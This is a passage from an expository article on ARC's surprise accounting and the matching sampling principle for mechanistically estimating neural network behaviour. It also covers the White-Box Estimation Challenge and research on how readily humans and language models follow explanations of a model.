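**The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Every gate input in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two partners passes through a NOT gate. In later layers, and at the final gate, either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs of partners, so this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation. Partners in the first layer are therefore always opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the two gates they feed are of different kinds, the outputs are opposites too. If the gates are the same kind, the outputs are uncorrelated on average. Someone who has noticed nothing about which kind each gate is expects each case half the time, so the correlation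 halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This makes it slightly less likely that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE, and the chance that the output is TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so describing this pattern takes 7 bits. The pattern keeps the two halves opposite at every layer, and the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. The OR of a value and its opposite is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

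| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves barely more than that. Starting with the AND and OR pattern instead would raise the total from 107.25 to 114.25 bits, because without the NOT gates that pattern gives no information about the output. Together the two patterns save 84 bits. A search that adds one step at a time and keeps only steps that shorten the total could easily miss a combination like this.

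### Full understanding

To decide when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the phenomenon. If only one random circuit in 2²³ has some property, then selecting a circuit with that property takes 23 bits of optimization. ARC considers a network fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimization that training used to select the network. If the total is higher, the explanation still relies on coincidences that the selection can't account for, and there is probably structure left to find.

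ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it with every gate reversed, and joining the halves with an OR. This fixes 23 two-way choices, which matches the total, so ARC concludes that there is no further structure to exploit.

However, another explanation needs slightly fewer bits. The final OR is TRUE unless both halves are FALSE, and the halves don't have to be exact opposites to prevent that. Depending on the NOT gates that follow, two partner gates could both be OR, or both be AND, without making the output FALSE. Three of the four combinations would work for each pair, so noting that a pair is one of the three takes only log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. The total drops to 18.9 bits. A complete explanation can take fewer than 23 bits because ARC's construction selected for more than the output needed.

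ARC expects explanations of this kind to exist because it assumes that whenever something would otherwise be a very large coincidence, there is some structure behind it that a heuristic explanation could use. Small coincidences do happen for no reason. For example, Wu checked that the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, and there is probably no short argument for why. A random sequence would do the same about half the time, so there is only 1 bit of surprise to explain.

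### Finding the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, in January 2026. ARC has spent the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a small group of neurons after each.

**Ten weights.** The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on the difference between its two scores, which always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with a₀ and a₁ positive. If the pair of numbers is a point on a plane, lines from the origin divide the plane into six wedges, and a₀ and a₁ are constant within each wedge. A perfect network would switch its answer exactly on the line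 x₀ = x₁, which runs through two of the wedges. ARC explains the accuracy as follows:

- Rescaling the neurons puts the network in a standard form. This works for any weights, so it costs nothing.
- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1, have to be right. This costs 14 bits.
- In the four wedges away from the line, the right one of a₀ and a₁ has to be larger. This costs 4 bits.
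- In the two wedges that contain the line, a₀ and a₁ have to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹. This costs 11 bits for each wedge, or 22 in total.

The sum is 40 bits. These facts imply an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, so almost no surprise remains. A less precise explanation wouldn't lower the total. Checking that a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2⁵ would take 12 fewer bits, but the network's low error rate would then be about 12 bits more surprising.

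ARC considers it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimization, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. The researchers also learned from the explanation how to write by hand a ten-weight network that is always right and uses only the weights +1 and −1.

The next network has 32 weights and four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The explanation of the ten-weight network checks every wedge separately, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so an explanation that checked each one would soon take more bits than the weights themselves. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one check. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The researchers could again build a better network by hand,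 with an accuracy of 99.99%.

**432 weights.** This network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Its weights take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so even at 1 bit per region, ARC could check at most 13,824 regions before exceeding that limit. Instead, the researchers looked for neurons with recognizable jobs. They found five, which barely depend on the other 11:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest.
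- Neuron 4 holds how much the latest number raised that maximum.
- Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far, minus the latest.
- Neuron 6 holds the same thing, but leaves out the second-latest number when finding the maximum.
- Neuron 1 also holds the same thing, but leaves out the third-latest.

(All of these treat the maximum as 0 if every number is negative.) Suppose the network has read 3, 9, 5 and 7. Neurons 6 and 7 both hold 9 − 7 = 2, since leaving out the 5 doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the 9, so it holds 7 − 7 = 0. Because neurons 7 and 1 differ, the 9 must be the largest number. Because neuron 1 holds 0, the latest number must be the largest of the rest, and so the second-largest overall. The researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes a maximum with each of the ten numbers left out, and it is right 99% of the time.

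This is a convincing account of one way to do the task, but it doesn't predict the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and are less accurate for more complicated neurons. Assuming the trained network works like the handmade one would give an estimate of about 99%, which misses most of the trained network's mistakes. A cruder estimate, based only on there being ten positions to choose from, would be 10%. ARC expects that a good estimate will have to combine neuron descriptions like these with symmetry-based checks of regions, mostly done by an algorithm.

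ARC published the 432-weight network as an open challenge, and nobody seems to have announced a solution by early December 2026. ARC's own progress has been on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports good estimates for wide untrained networks, but Hilton expects trained ones to be much harder. The public contest described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) also uses random networks. The ARC researcher who wrote about AlphaZero's training script said in June 2026 that good small examples of how to use learned structure would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

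### Disputes over the count

Counting bits of surprise requires judgment. The 40 bits for the ten-weight network could just as well be 39, because it doesn't matter which neuron has the positive input weight and which has the negative one. The circuit's total depends on whether we require partner gates to differ. These differences are small compared with the gap between 107 bits and 23. Choosing a code for any other description involves similar decisions.

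The choice of phenomenon matters much more. If the phenomenon is the average accuracy of the largest-of-four network, an estimate of 99.9% leaves almost nothing unexplained. If it is the network's answer to each of 16.8 million sequences, the explanation also has to account for the individual mistakes. Listing those takes just under 240,000 bits, compared with 266,240 for the weights. ARC's circuit avoids this issue because it makes no mistakes.

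It's also unclear how to count the surprise for a realistic estimate. Wu did not count it for the ten-number network but strongly suspects that the total is too high. One reason to agree is that the method uses about 13,600 table entries calculated from only 8,512 weights, and any of those entries may add surprise. So this estimate, which ARC offered as a heuristic explanation of a trained network, probably doesn't count as full understanding.

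Another objection is that nobody knows how many bits of optimization a training run uses. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but usually far too high. Wu suggests lowering it if the network's performance doesn't depend on the exact weights. The local learning coefficient is meant to measure this property, so estimates of volume might provide the missing number. For the ten-weight network, researchers could measure the number directly by drawing random weights about a trillion times (2⁴⁰) and counting how many of the resulting networks do as well as the trained one. The result would depend on the range they drew the weights from. For 432 weights this is probably impossible, and a limit that is too high would let a poor explanation pass. Partly for such reasons, ARC now focuses on whether its estimates can match random sampling with the same amount of compute.

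Finally, an explanation could just list outputs, for example by reporting that the circuit output TRUE on each of 100 inputs. Each result could have been otherwise, so the explanation has 100 bits of surprise. The other 156 inputs are as surprising as before, because under the presumption of independence the 100 results give no information about them. The total is still 256 bits. Running the circuit on every input proves that it always outputs TRUE, but the total is again 256 bits, so this explains nothing. ARC does accept a list of answers, such as a lookup table of memorized facts, when no other explanation has a lower total.

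The rule also penalizes selective evidence. Christiano and colleagues admit that true arguments can make an estimate worse, and that someone who looks for misleading ones will usually find them. Suppose 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, sum to 0. An advocate could prove that 50 particular numbers are +1 and leave out the others, which would move the estimate from 0 to 50. Stating those 50 facts takes 50 bits, and the remaining numbers all being −1 adds another 50 bits of surprise. Without any argument, a sum of exactly 0 has less than 4 bits of surprise.

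Surprise accounting works only if people also count the choices they made while searching for an explanation. Someone who tries 1,000 patterns and reports the one that fits has made a choice worth about 10 bits, even if the pattern itself looks simple. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by giving them adjustable numbers and using gradient descent to minimize the total surprise. Such a search would make a very large number of choices, and the result would be meaningful only if the first term included all of them.

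## Estimates that compete with sampling

Running the largest-of-four network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points. After N runs, the squared error of such an estimate is on average the variance of the output divided by N, however complicated the network is. This makes sampling hard for ARC's estimates to match.

Sampling does badly on rare events. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. ARC points out that if the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens about once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and sampling needs about that many runs to find one. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can instead estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the three, which takes about three million runs.

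### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling. The estimator is a program that takes in a network's weights, an explanation of those weights and a tolerance ε. For every setting of the weights, there has to be some explanation that lets the estimator meet four conditions:

- **Length.** The explanation is no longer than a constant times the number of weights.
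- **Compute.** The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error.** The squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random runs would achieve on average.
- **Mechanism.** The estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure and doesn't generalize from sampled outputs.

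With ε = 0.01, the estimator can use as much compute as 10,000 runs of the network and may be off by a hundredth of the output's standard deviation. The same estimator has to work for every network with that architecture, so anything specific to one network has to be in that network's explanation.

The length condition is much weaker than in the earlier tests. Under a two-part code, an explanation as long as the weights saves nothing. Here it can pass if it sufficiently reduces the compute needed for estimation. ARC still limits the length because it wants to update the explanation at every step of training, about as fast as the weights change. It also thinks that an object with far more structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence.

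In this simple form, the principle has a loophole. The explanation could just contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC's full statement therefore gives the network a second input, a context c drawn at random, and asks for the average output in that context:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

G is the estimator, M_θ is the network with weights θ, and π is the explanation, which can't depend on the context c. If the context has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, far too many to write down an answer for each, so the explanation has to help with contexts that nobody chose beforehand. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could itself be a program for the network to run, and no explanation written in advance could cover every program.

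### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and its explanation contains only a simple argument that the average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the runs establish the output only for those 100 inputs and the estimate for the rest remains 0. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator may answer 1 only if given that explanation.

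The estimator may run the network and choose inputs at random, but it may not assume that the cases it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. An ARC researcher applies the same rule to the network's parts. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator can't conclude that they are correlated in general.

This seems to throw away the very inference that makes sampling work. ARC's reply is that structure can make up for it. Imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50%, and suppose the gap is too large to be chance. Sampling would detect it in about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that there must be a reason for the gap, and considers two:

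- Some gates may share inputs, which makes them correlated. The explanation can point this out, and the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.
- The circuit may depend only on the first 10 bits, and its 1,024 possible outputs may just happen to include slightly more 0s. The explanation can then say that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases.

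If there is only enough compute for 512 runs, the estimator in the second case checks half the cases and guesses 50% for the rest. Its typical error is 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. Because this improvement is small, ARC asks only for estimators that match sampling. It hopes that an estimator that does this everywhere will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, as trained networks presumably have.

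One surprising consequence of the conjecture is that someone should be able to estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### Following distributions through a network

The strongest evidence so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have layers of neurons and no attention. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output on random Gaussian inputs, given its weights.

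Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of the activations at each layer. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages and the second-order ones are the covariances between pairs. Those of third and higher order describe how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method chooses a maximum order K and then works forward:

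1. It starts from the inputs, whose cumulants are known exactly.
2. When a weight matrix combines the neurons, it calculates the cumulants of the sums from the cumulants of the terms.
3. When the network turns negative numbers into zeros, it approximates this step with a polynomial that suits a Gaussian, calculates the new cumulants and drops most of those above order K.
4. It repeats this for every layer and reads off the average output at the end.

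For example, if a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero and its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is about 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer adds two such outputs with weights 1 and −0.5, its average input is about 0.20, which can be calculated without running the network. That neuron's average output also depends on how much its input varies, which follows from the covariances of the two outputs.

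Width helps because a sum of many weakly related numbers is close to Gaussian, so its higher-order cumulants are small. Including one more order of cumulants divides the squared error by roughly the width and multiplies the work by roughly the same factor. A naive version fails because every neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and the error from dropping the terms in which a neuron repeats doesn't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore had to treat those terms more exactly.

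They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a large enough width n, the basic method matches sampling. Storing the cumulants more compactly makes it faster by a factor of n, if the target error is small enough. The proofs apply to networks that use polynomials instead of the step that turns negative numbers into zeros, but the experiments used that step.

The experiments measured work in arithmetic operations and used about 17 billion random runs to establish the true averages. With a width of 256 and two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling for the same number of operations. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. It also often runs slower than sampling on actual hardware, because ARC didn't try to optimize the code.

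Cumulant propagation had a greater advantage over sampling for rare events. Wu and colleagues measured how often an output crosses a high threshold in four-layer networks. With compute equal to 5,695 runs of the network, sampling was worse than guessing zero when the event happened less than once in 5,695 inputs. Cumulant propagation was still within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer.

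Similar methods work for some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers several, including the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. None of these problems involves learned weights.

### Deeper networks and a public contest

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with depth no faster than (L/n)^K, up to a constant that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The ratio of depth to width should therefore indicate how hard a network is.

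| Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | How cumulant methods did against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times less error |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times less error |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Behind once K reached 4 |
| 256 | 32 (contest, Phase 1) | 1/8 | Behind |
| 1,024 | 16 (contest, Phase 2) | 1/64 | No published result |

The last two rows are from the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which Hilton and colleagues announced in June 2026. Contestants write a program that receives a network's weights and predicts the average activation of each neuron within a fixed budget of arithmetic. They may use any method, including sampling. In both phases the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, multiplies each entry's squared error by the share of the budget it uses, or by a minimum share if it uses less.

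The organizers reported that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, they made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods. The new networks have the same depth-to-width ratio as the four-layer networks on which cumulant methods did well. Phase 2 closed on October 17, and as of early December the organizers don't seem to have published final results for either phase.

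*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) summarizes what some Phase 1 contestants publicly reported about their methods. Several strong entries ran the network on about 66,000 inputs, spread as evenly as possible over all directions. Team Puffi built a mechanistic estimator with 77% less error than the third-order method of Wu and colleagues and 48% less than their fourth-order method, using about 1/200th of the fourth-order method's computation. Its error was still eight times that of evenly spread sampling on the same networks.

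Team Puffi did better by combining the two approaches. It used an analytic description of the first nine layers to correct a sampled estimate, which cut the error by about 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Another contestant calculated that an estimator with the exact average and covariance of every neuron at every layer would have come only about fifth. So at this depth, a Gaussian description of the activations loses too much information, even when its averages and covariances are exact.

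The published methods may not be typical. The first version of the summary, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and that almost none of those had a public description. The contest also measures something slightly different from what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes for the ideas that most improve understanding, and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

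### A formal test that failed

If every problem had a mechanistic estimator that was strictly better than sampling, researchers could search for better estimators without having to agree on what "mechanistic" means. ARC conjectured something like this in 2026. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC hoped that every problem would have a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup.

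Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that the general conjecture is very likely false. They found estimators with finite cumulative squared error for several problems, including random logical formulas. But in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture in which the estimator can only query random functions, and the team verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. Extending the counterexample to ordinary computation may require assuming that some problem is hard to compute.

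The result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only a tie with sampling. ARC treats it as weak evidence against the principle and stronger evidence against the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for it. Such a substitute was already hard to find, because evenly spread sampling can also be strictly better than random sampling without being mechanistic.

### What this shows about trained networks

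None of these results applies directly to trained networks. Hilton compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. In a random network, the largest departures from a Gaussian are of low order, so the method can drop the higher-order ones. Training can make particular high-order relationships important, and an explanation would have to identify which ones to track.

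ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output layer's weights are trained. It treats the network as a high-degree polynomial and includes tables of its coefficients in the explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the tables fit within the length limit. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these tables. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

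Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They adjusted its weights to reduce the estimated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates' guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

Real inputs are another obstacle, because the estimator needs to know the distribution of inputs and nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. The ARC researcher suggests learning the distribution from examples, arguing that training may have selected the weights to fool people but nothing has selected the data to do so. ARC has spent very little time on this so far.

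### Finding an explanation that exists

The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. To make it useful, ARC also has a version called "train and explain". For any training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into an explanation in about the same time. It would record each piece of structure as it forms during training. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computing time would double.

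An explanation found in this way may be impossible to check. Suppose training tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. The explaining algorithm can report this selection, but nobody can confirm it by looking at the weights. A compact proof is valid even if the explanation behind it is wrong, but this kind of estimator relies on the explanation being correct. ARC accepts this limitation because the principle would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs.

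One possible approach is to compress the weights. The explanation would be a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds them, and the estimator would treat that program as random. This assumes that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the weights compressible. Hilton doubts that the approach works in quite this form, because if a network begins by irreversibly scrambling its own weights, the structure that matters may be in the scrambled result.

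David Matolcsi, who has collaborated with ARC, described the difficulty of finding explanations as a main obstacle in a critique of its agenda. Most of the work on matching sampling came later, but it has concentrated on random networks, where the estimator needs no explanation, so his objection still stands.

Cryptography gives a concrete reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles a program so that, roughly, nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its outputs. The original program could still serve as the explanation, but finding it might be infeasible. The ARC researcher concludes that if someone could scramble a network this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and gives this as a reason to watch training. That wouldn't help with a network whose training nobody recorded.

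In 2025, ARC's Eric Neyman proposed the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a precise version of ARC's assumption that very large coincidences have structure behind them. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without ever giving two inputs the same output. Call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of breaking the rule, so a random circuit would be special only by an extraordinary coincidence. Neyman conjectured that there is a fast checking program that accepts every special circuit when given the right short advice, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

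The advice needn't be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept a few circuits. The conjecture would be true if every special circuit had a short proof that it is special. Such proofs would exist if NP = coNP, meaning that whenever no example of an efficiently checkable kind exists, there is a short proof that none does. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026.

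Most interpretability researchers look for explanations in trained networks, often by searching for a small circuit that reproduces some behavior. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of this search are hard in MLPs, and that some are hard even to solve approximately. The basic results assume that P ≠ NP. Other results, which rely on the separate assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], show that the search stays hard even when features such as circuit size are small. Both assumptions would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but AI systems refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. This removes one argument for each assumption but doesn't show that either is false.

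The obfuscation argument needs more than P ≠ NP, because the known constructions assume that particular cryptographic problems are hard. The results on circuit search are for the worst case, so they don't show that circuits are hard to find in the networks people actually train. They also assume that the searcher has only the finished weights, whereas ARC's explaining algorithm would have access to every training step.

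## Short descriptions no one can follow and long ones people can

ARC would accept an explanation as long as the weights, because an algorithm will use it and nobody has to read it. Researchers who write explanations for people usually want short ones, on the assumption that short descriptions are easier to follow. That assumption often fails. The length of a description is the number of bits in it, while the effort of following it is the work a reader does to get from the description to an answer. The two can differ widely even for very simple tasks:

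| | Easy for people to follow | Hard or impossible for people to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | `max(a,b)`, 64 bits | `a^(a^b)&-(a<b)`, 112 bits |
| **Long** | 64 rules, starting with "If either number is 63, answer 63", about 17,800 bits | The weights of the miniature transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, 266,240 bits |

The C expression `a^(a^b)&-(a<b)` also returns the larger of two whole numbers. It finds the binary digits where a and b differ, and if a is smaller, it flips those digits of a, which turns a into b. A programmer who has seen the trick before can read it at a glance, but most people would have to work through it digit by digit.

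Some short programs are easy to read but take too long to follow. Among Turing machines (very simple idealized computers) with five states and two symbols, the one that runs longest before halting has ten instructions, which can be written in about 46 bits. Each instruction writes a 0 or a 1, moves one cell left or right, and sets the next state. But the machine takes 47,176,870 steps to halt. A person doing one step per second would need a year and a half.

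### What makes a long description easy to follow

The 64 rules take more than 270 times as many bits as `max(a,b)`, yet a child could use them. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Each rule makes sense on its own, and the reader only has to remember that none of the earlier ones applied.

Familiar words also help. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but a single item can contain a lot. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to someone who doesn't recognize them and three to someone who knows the agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. In coding terms, the second reader already has part of the codebook. Likewise, `max(a,b)` can be short because it relies on readers already knowing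 what "max" means.

Finally, the parts of a description people can follow don't interact much. The miniature transformer has 8,320 weights, which form about 35 million pairs. The effect of one weight depends on the numbers the network multiplies it by. Ayonrinde and colleagues required independent additivity because people can't hold so many combinations in working memory.

A reader can follow every part of a description without understanding the whole. For example, anyone can use the full lookup table to find the larger of two numbers, but they would have to compare 2,016 pairs of entries to learn from it that swapping the numbers never changes the answer.

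### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, takes a program's running time into account. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives his definition. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be made at least s bits shorter. Claiming that the object arose in fewer than d steps therefore means accepting s bits of unexplained coincidence.

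Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, compares several kinds of strings:

- A long row of zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly.
- A random string is shallow too. The shortest program for it is about as long as the string and just prints it.
- The second million digits of π may be deep. Printing them directly takes a program of about 3.3 million bits. A very short program can calculate π and throw away the first million digits, but it takes longer to run. Nobody has proved that there isn't a program that is both short and fast.

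A long computation can leave a shallow result. When the five-state machine halts, its tape contains little more than the pattern 001 repeated 4,095 times, which a simple loop could print almost immediately. Bennett would call the machine's instructions "ambitious", meaning that they start a long computation but contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

AlphaZero's training script is ambitious in this sense, and the trained weights may be deep. Any program that prints the weights quickly probably has to contain most of them, which makes it far longer than the script. Depth is closely related to the time-limited complexity K^t, but it measures the time a program needs if it has almost no redundant bits. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* also connects depth with sophistication, if running time is measured by the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long.

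Chaitin's number, Omega, is an extreme case of a short description that leaves the computation to the receiver. It is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. Its first 30 binary digits determine which programs of up to 30 bits halt, while a table of the answers could have a billion entries. To find those answers, the receiver has to run programs side by side until the combined probability of the ones that have halted reaches the value given by the 30 digits. As the number of digits grows, the running time grows faster than any formula a computer can evaluate.

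Logical depth doesn't measure how hard something is for people. A computer finishes the five-state machine's 47 million steps in a fraction of a second. Depth also measures the time needed to produce an object, whereas someone studying a network wants to know how long it takes to answer a question about it. Even with a fast program for a particular object, nobody can prove that the object is shallow, because they would have to prove that no much shorter program produces the same object.

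### Experiments with readers

Lage and colleagues tested which features of an explanation slow people down. They wrote sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule listed conditions such as "rainy and grumpy" and the food groups that suited them. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether it would still be right if one condition changed. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 who passed the practice questions. For correct answers, they found the following effects:

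| Change to the rules | Average change in time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | about 1 second longer |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds longer |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds longer |
| Conditions repeated once more | 1 to 2 seconds longer, not statistically significant |
| Concepts defined separately and named, instead of written out in each rule | 8 to 13 seconds longer |

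One new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The researchers had expected names to help, but replacing repeated phrases with names, a standard way to compress a text, made people slower. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. Every question also involved a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to the names. Names that readers use hundreds of times, such as "max", are probably worth the effort of learning. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

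The number of steps also matters. When Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run simple models by hand for *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

Predicting what a model will do is also different from noticing that it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but the formula used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients.

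In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none. Eight coefficients is a very short description by the standards of neural networks, so even a very short description can be too long to follow, at least for readers with little training and only a few minutes.

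The researchers then tested people on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people gave their own estimates before they saw the model's. It also disappeared in the fourth when a message pointed out the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, which fits these results. But the researchers, who were looking for a flaw, had found this one by reading the formula, which adds $350,000 for each bathroom.

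*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an online study in which more correct explanations did not always help people predict a model's answers better. The explanations highlighted the parts of an input that supposedly mattered. Some participants may have done well by learning which shapes in the highlighted areas went with which answer, without understanding the model's rule.

### Language models as writers and readers

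Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models as readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also had language models write the explanations. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explained their answers. People and two other language models predicted how the model that wrote the explanation would answer a modified question. Explanations helped both the people and the models predict. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average for the weaker of the two language models and about 15 for the stronger, which gained less mostly because it already predicted well without explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a justification written after the answer.

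These gains don't show that the explanations accurately described how the models reached their answers. The gains also depend on what the reader already knows, much as the length of a message depends on the receiver's codebook.

That dependence can undermine the test. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of classifiers, including one that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the right answer would score 50%. On several tasks, a language model that saw only the task description and the possible answers scored above 70%, apparently by solving the task itself and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For one set of occupations, a method that described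 "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "D.D.S." got the same average score as one that described it with "Professor" and "Ph.D."

Replacing the answers with labels such as "Class 1" stops the reader from solving the task directly. But then the best explanation just gave the real name of each class. That explanation is extremely short and very useful to the reader, but it contains no information about how the classifier works. The explanations did help more on a harder task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance, so the test may still work where readers can't solve the problem themselves.

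*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without, and uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. It gives the models the same number of distinct tokens from each type of explanation, so that a wordier type has no advantage. This controls for length better than most comparisons do, but it still uses models in place of human readers.

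### Does anyone have to be able to read it?

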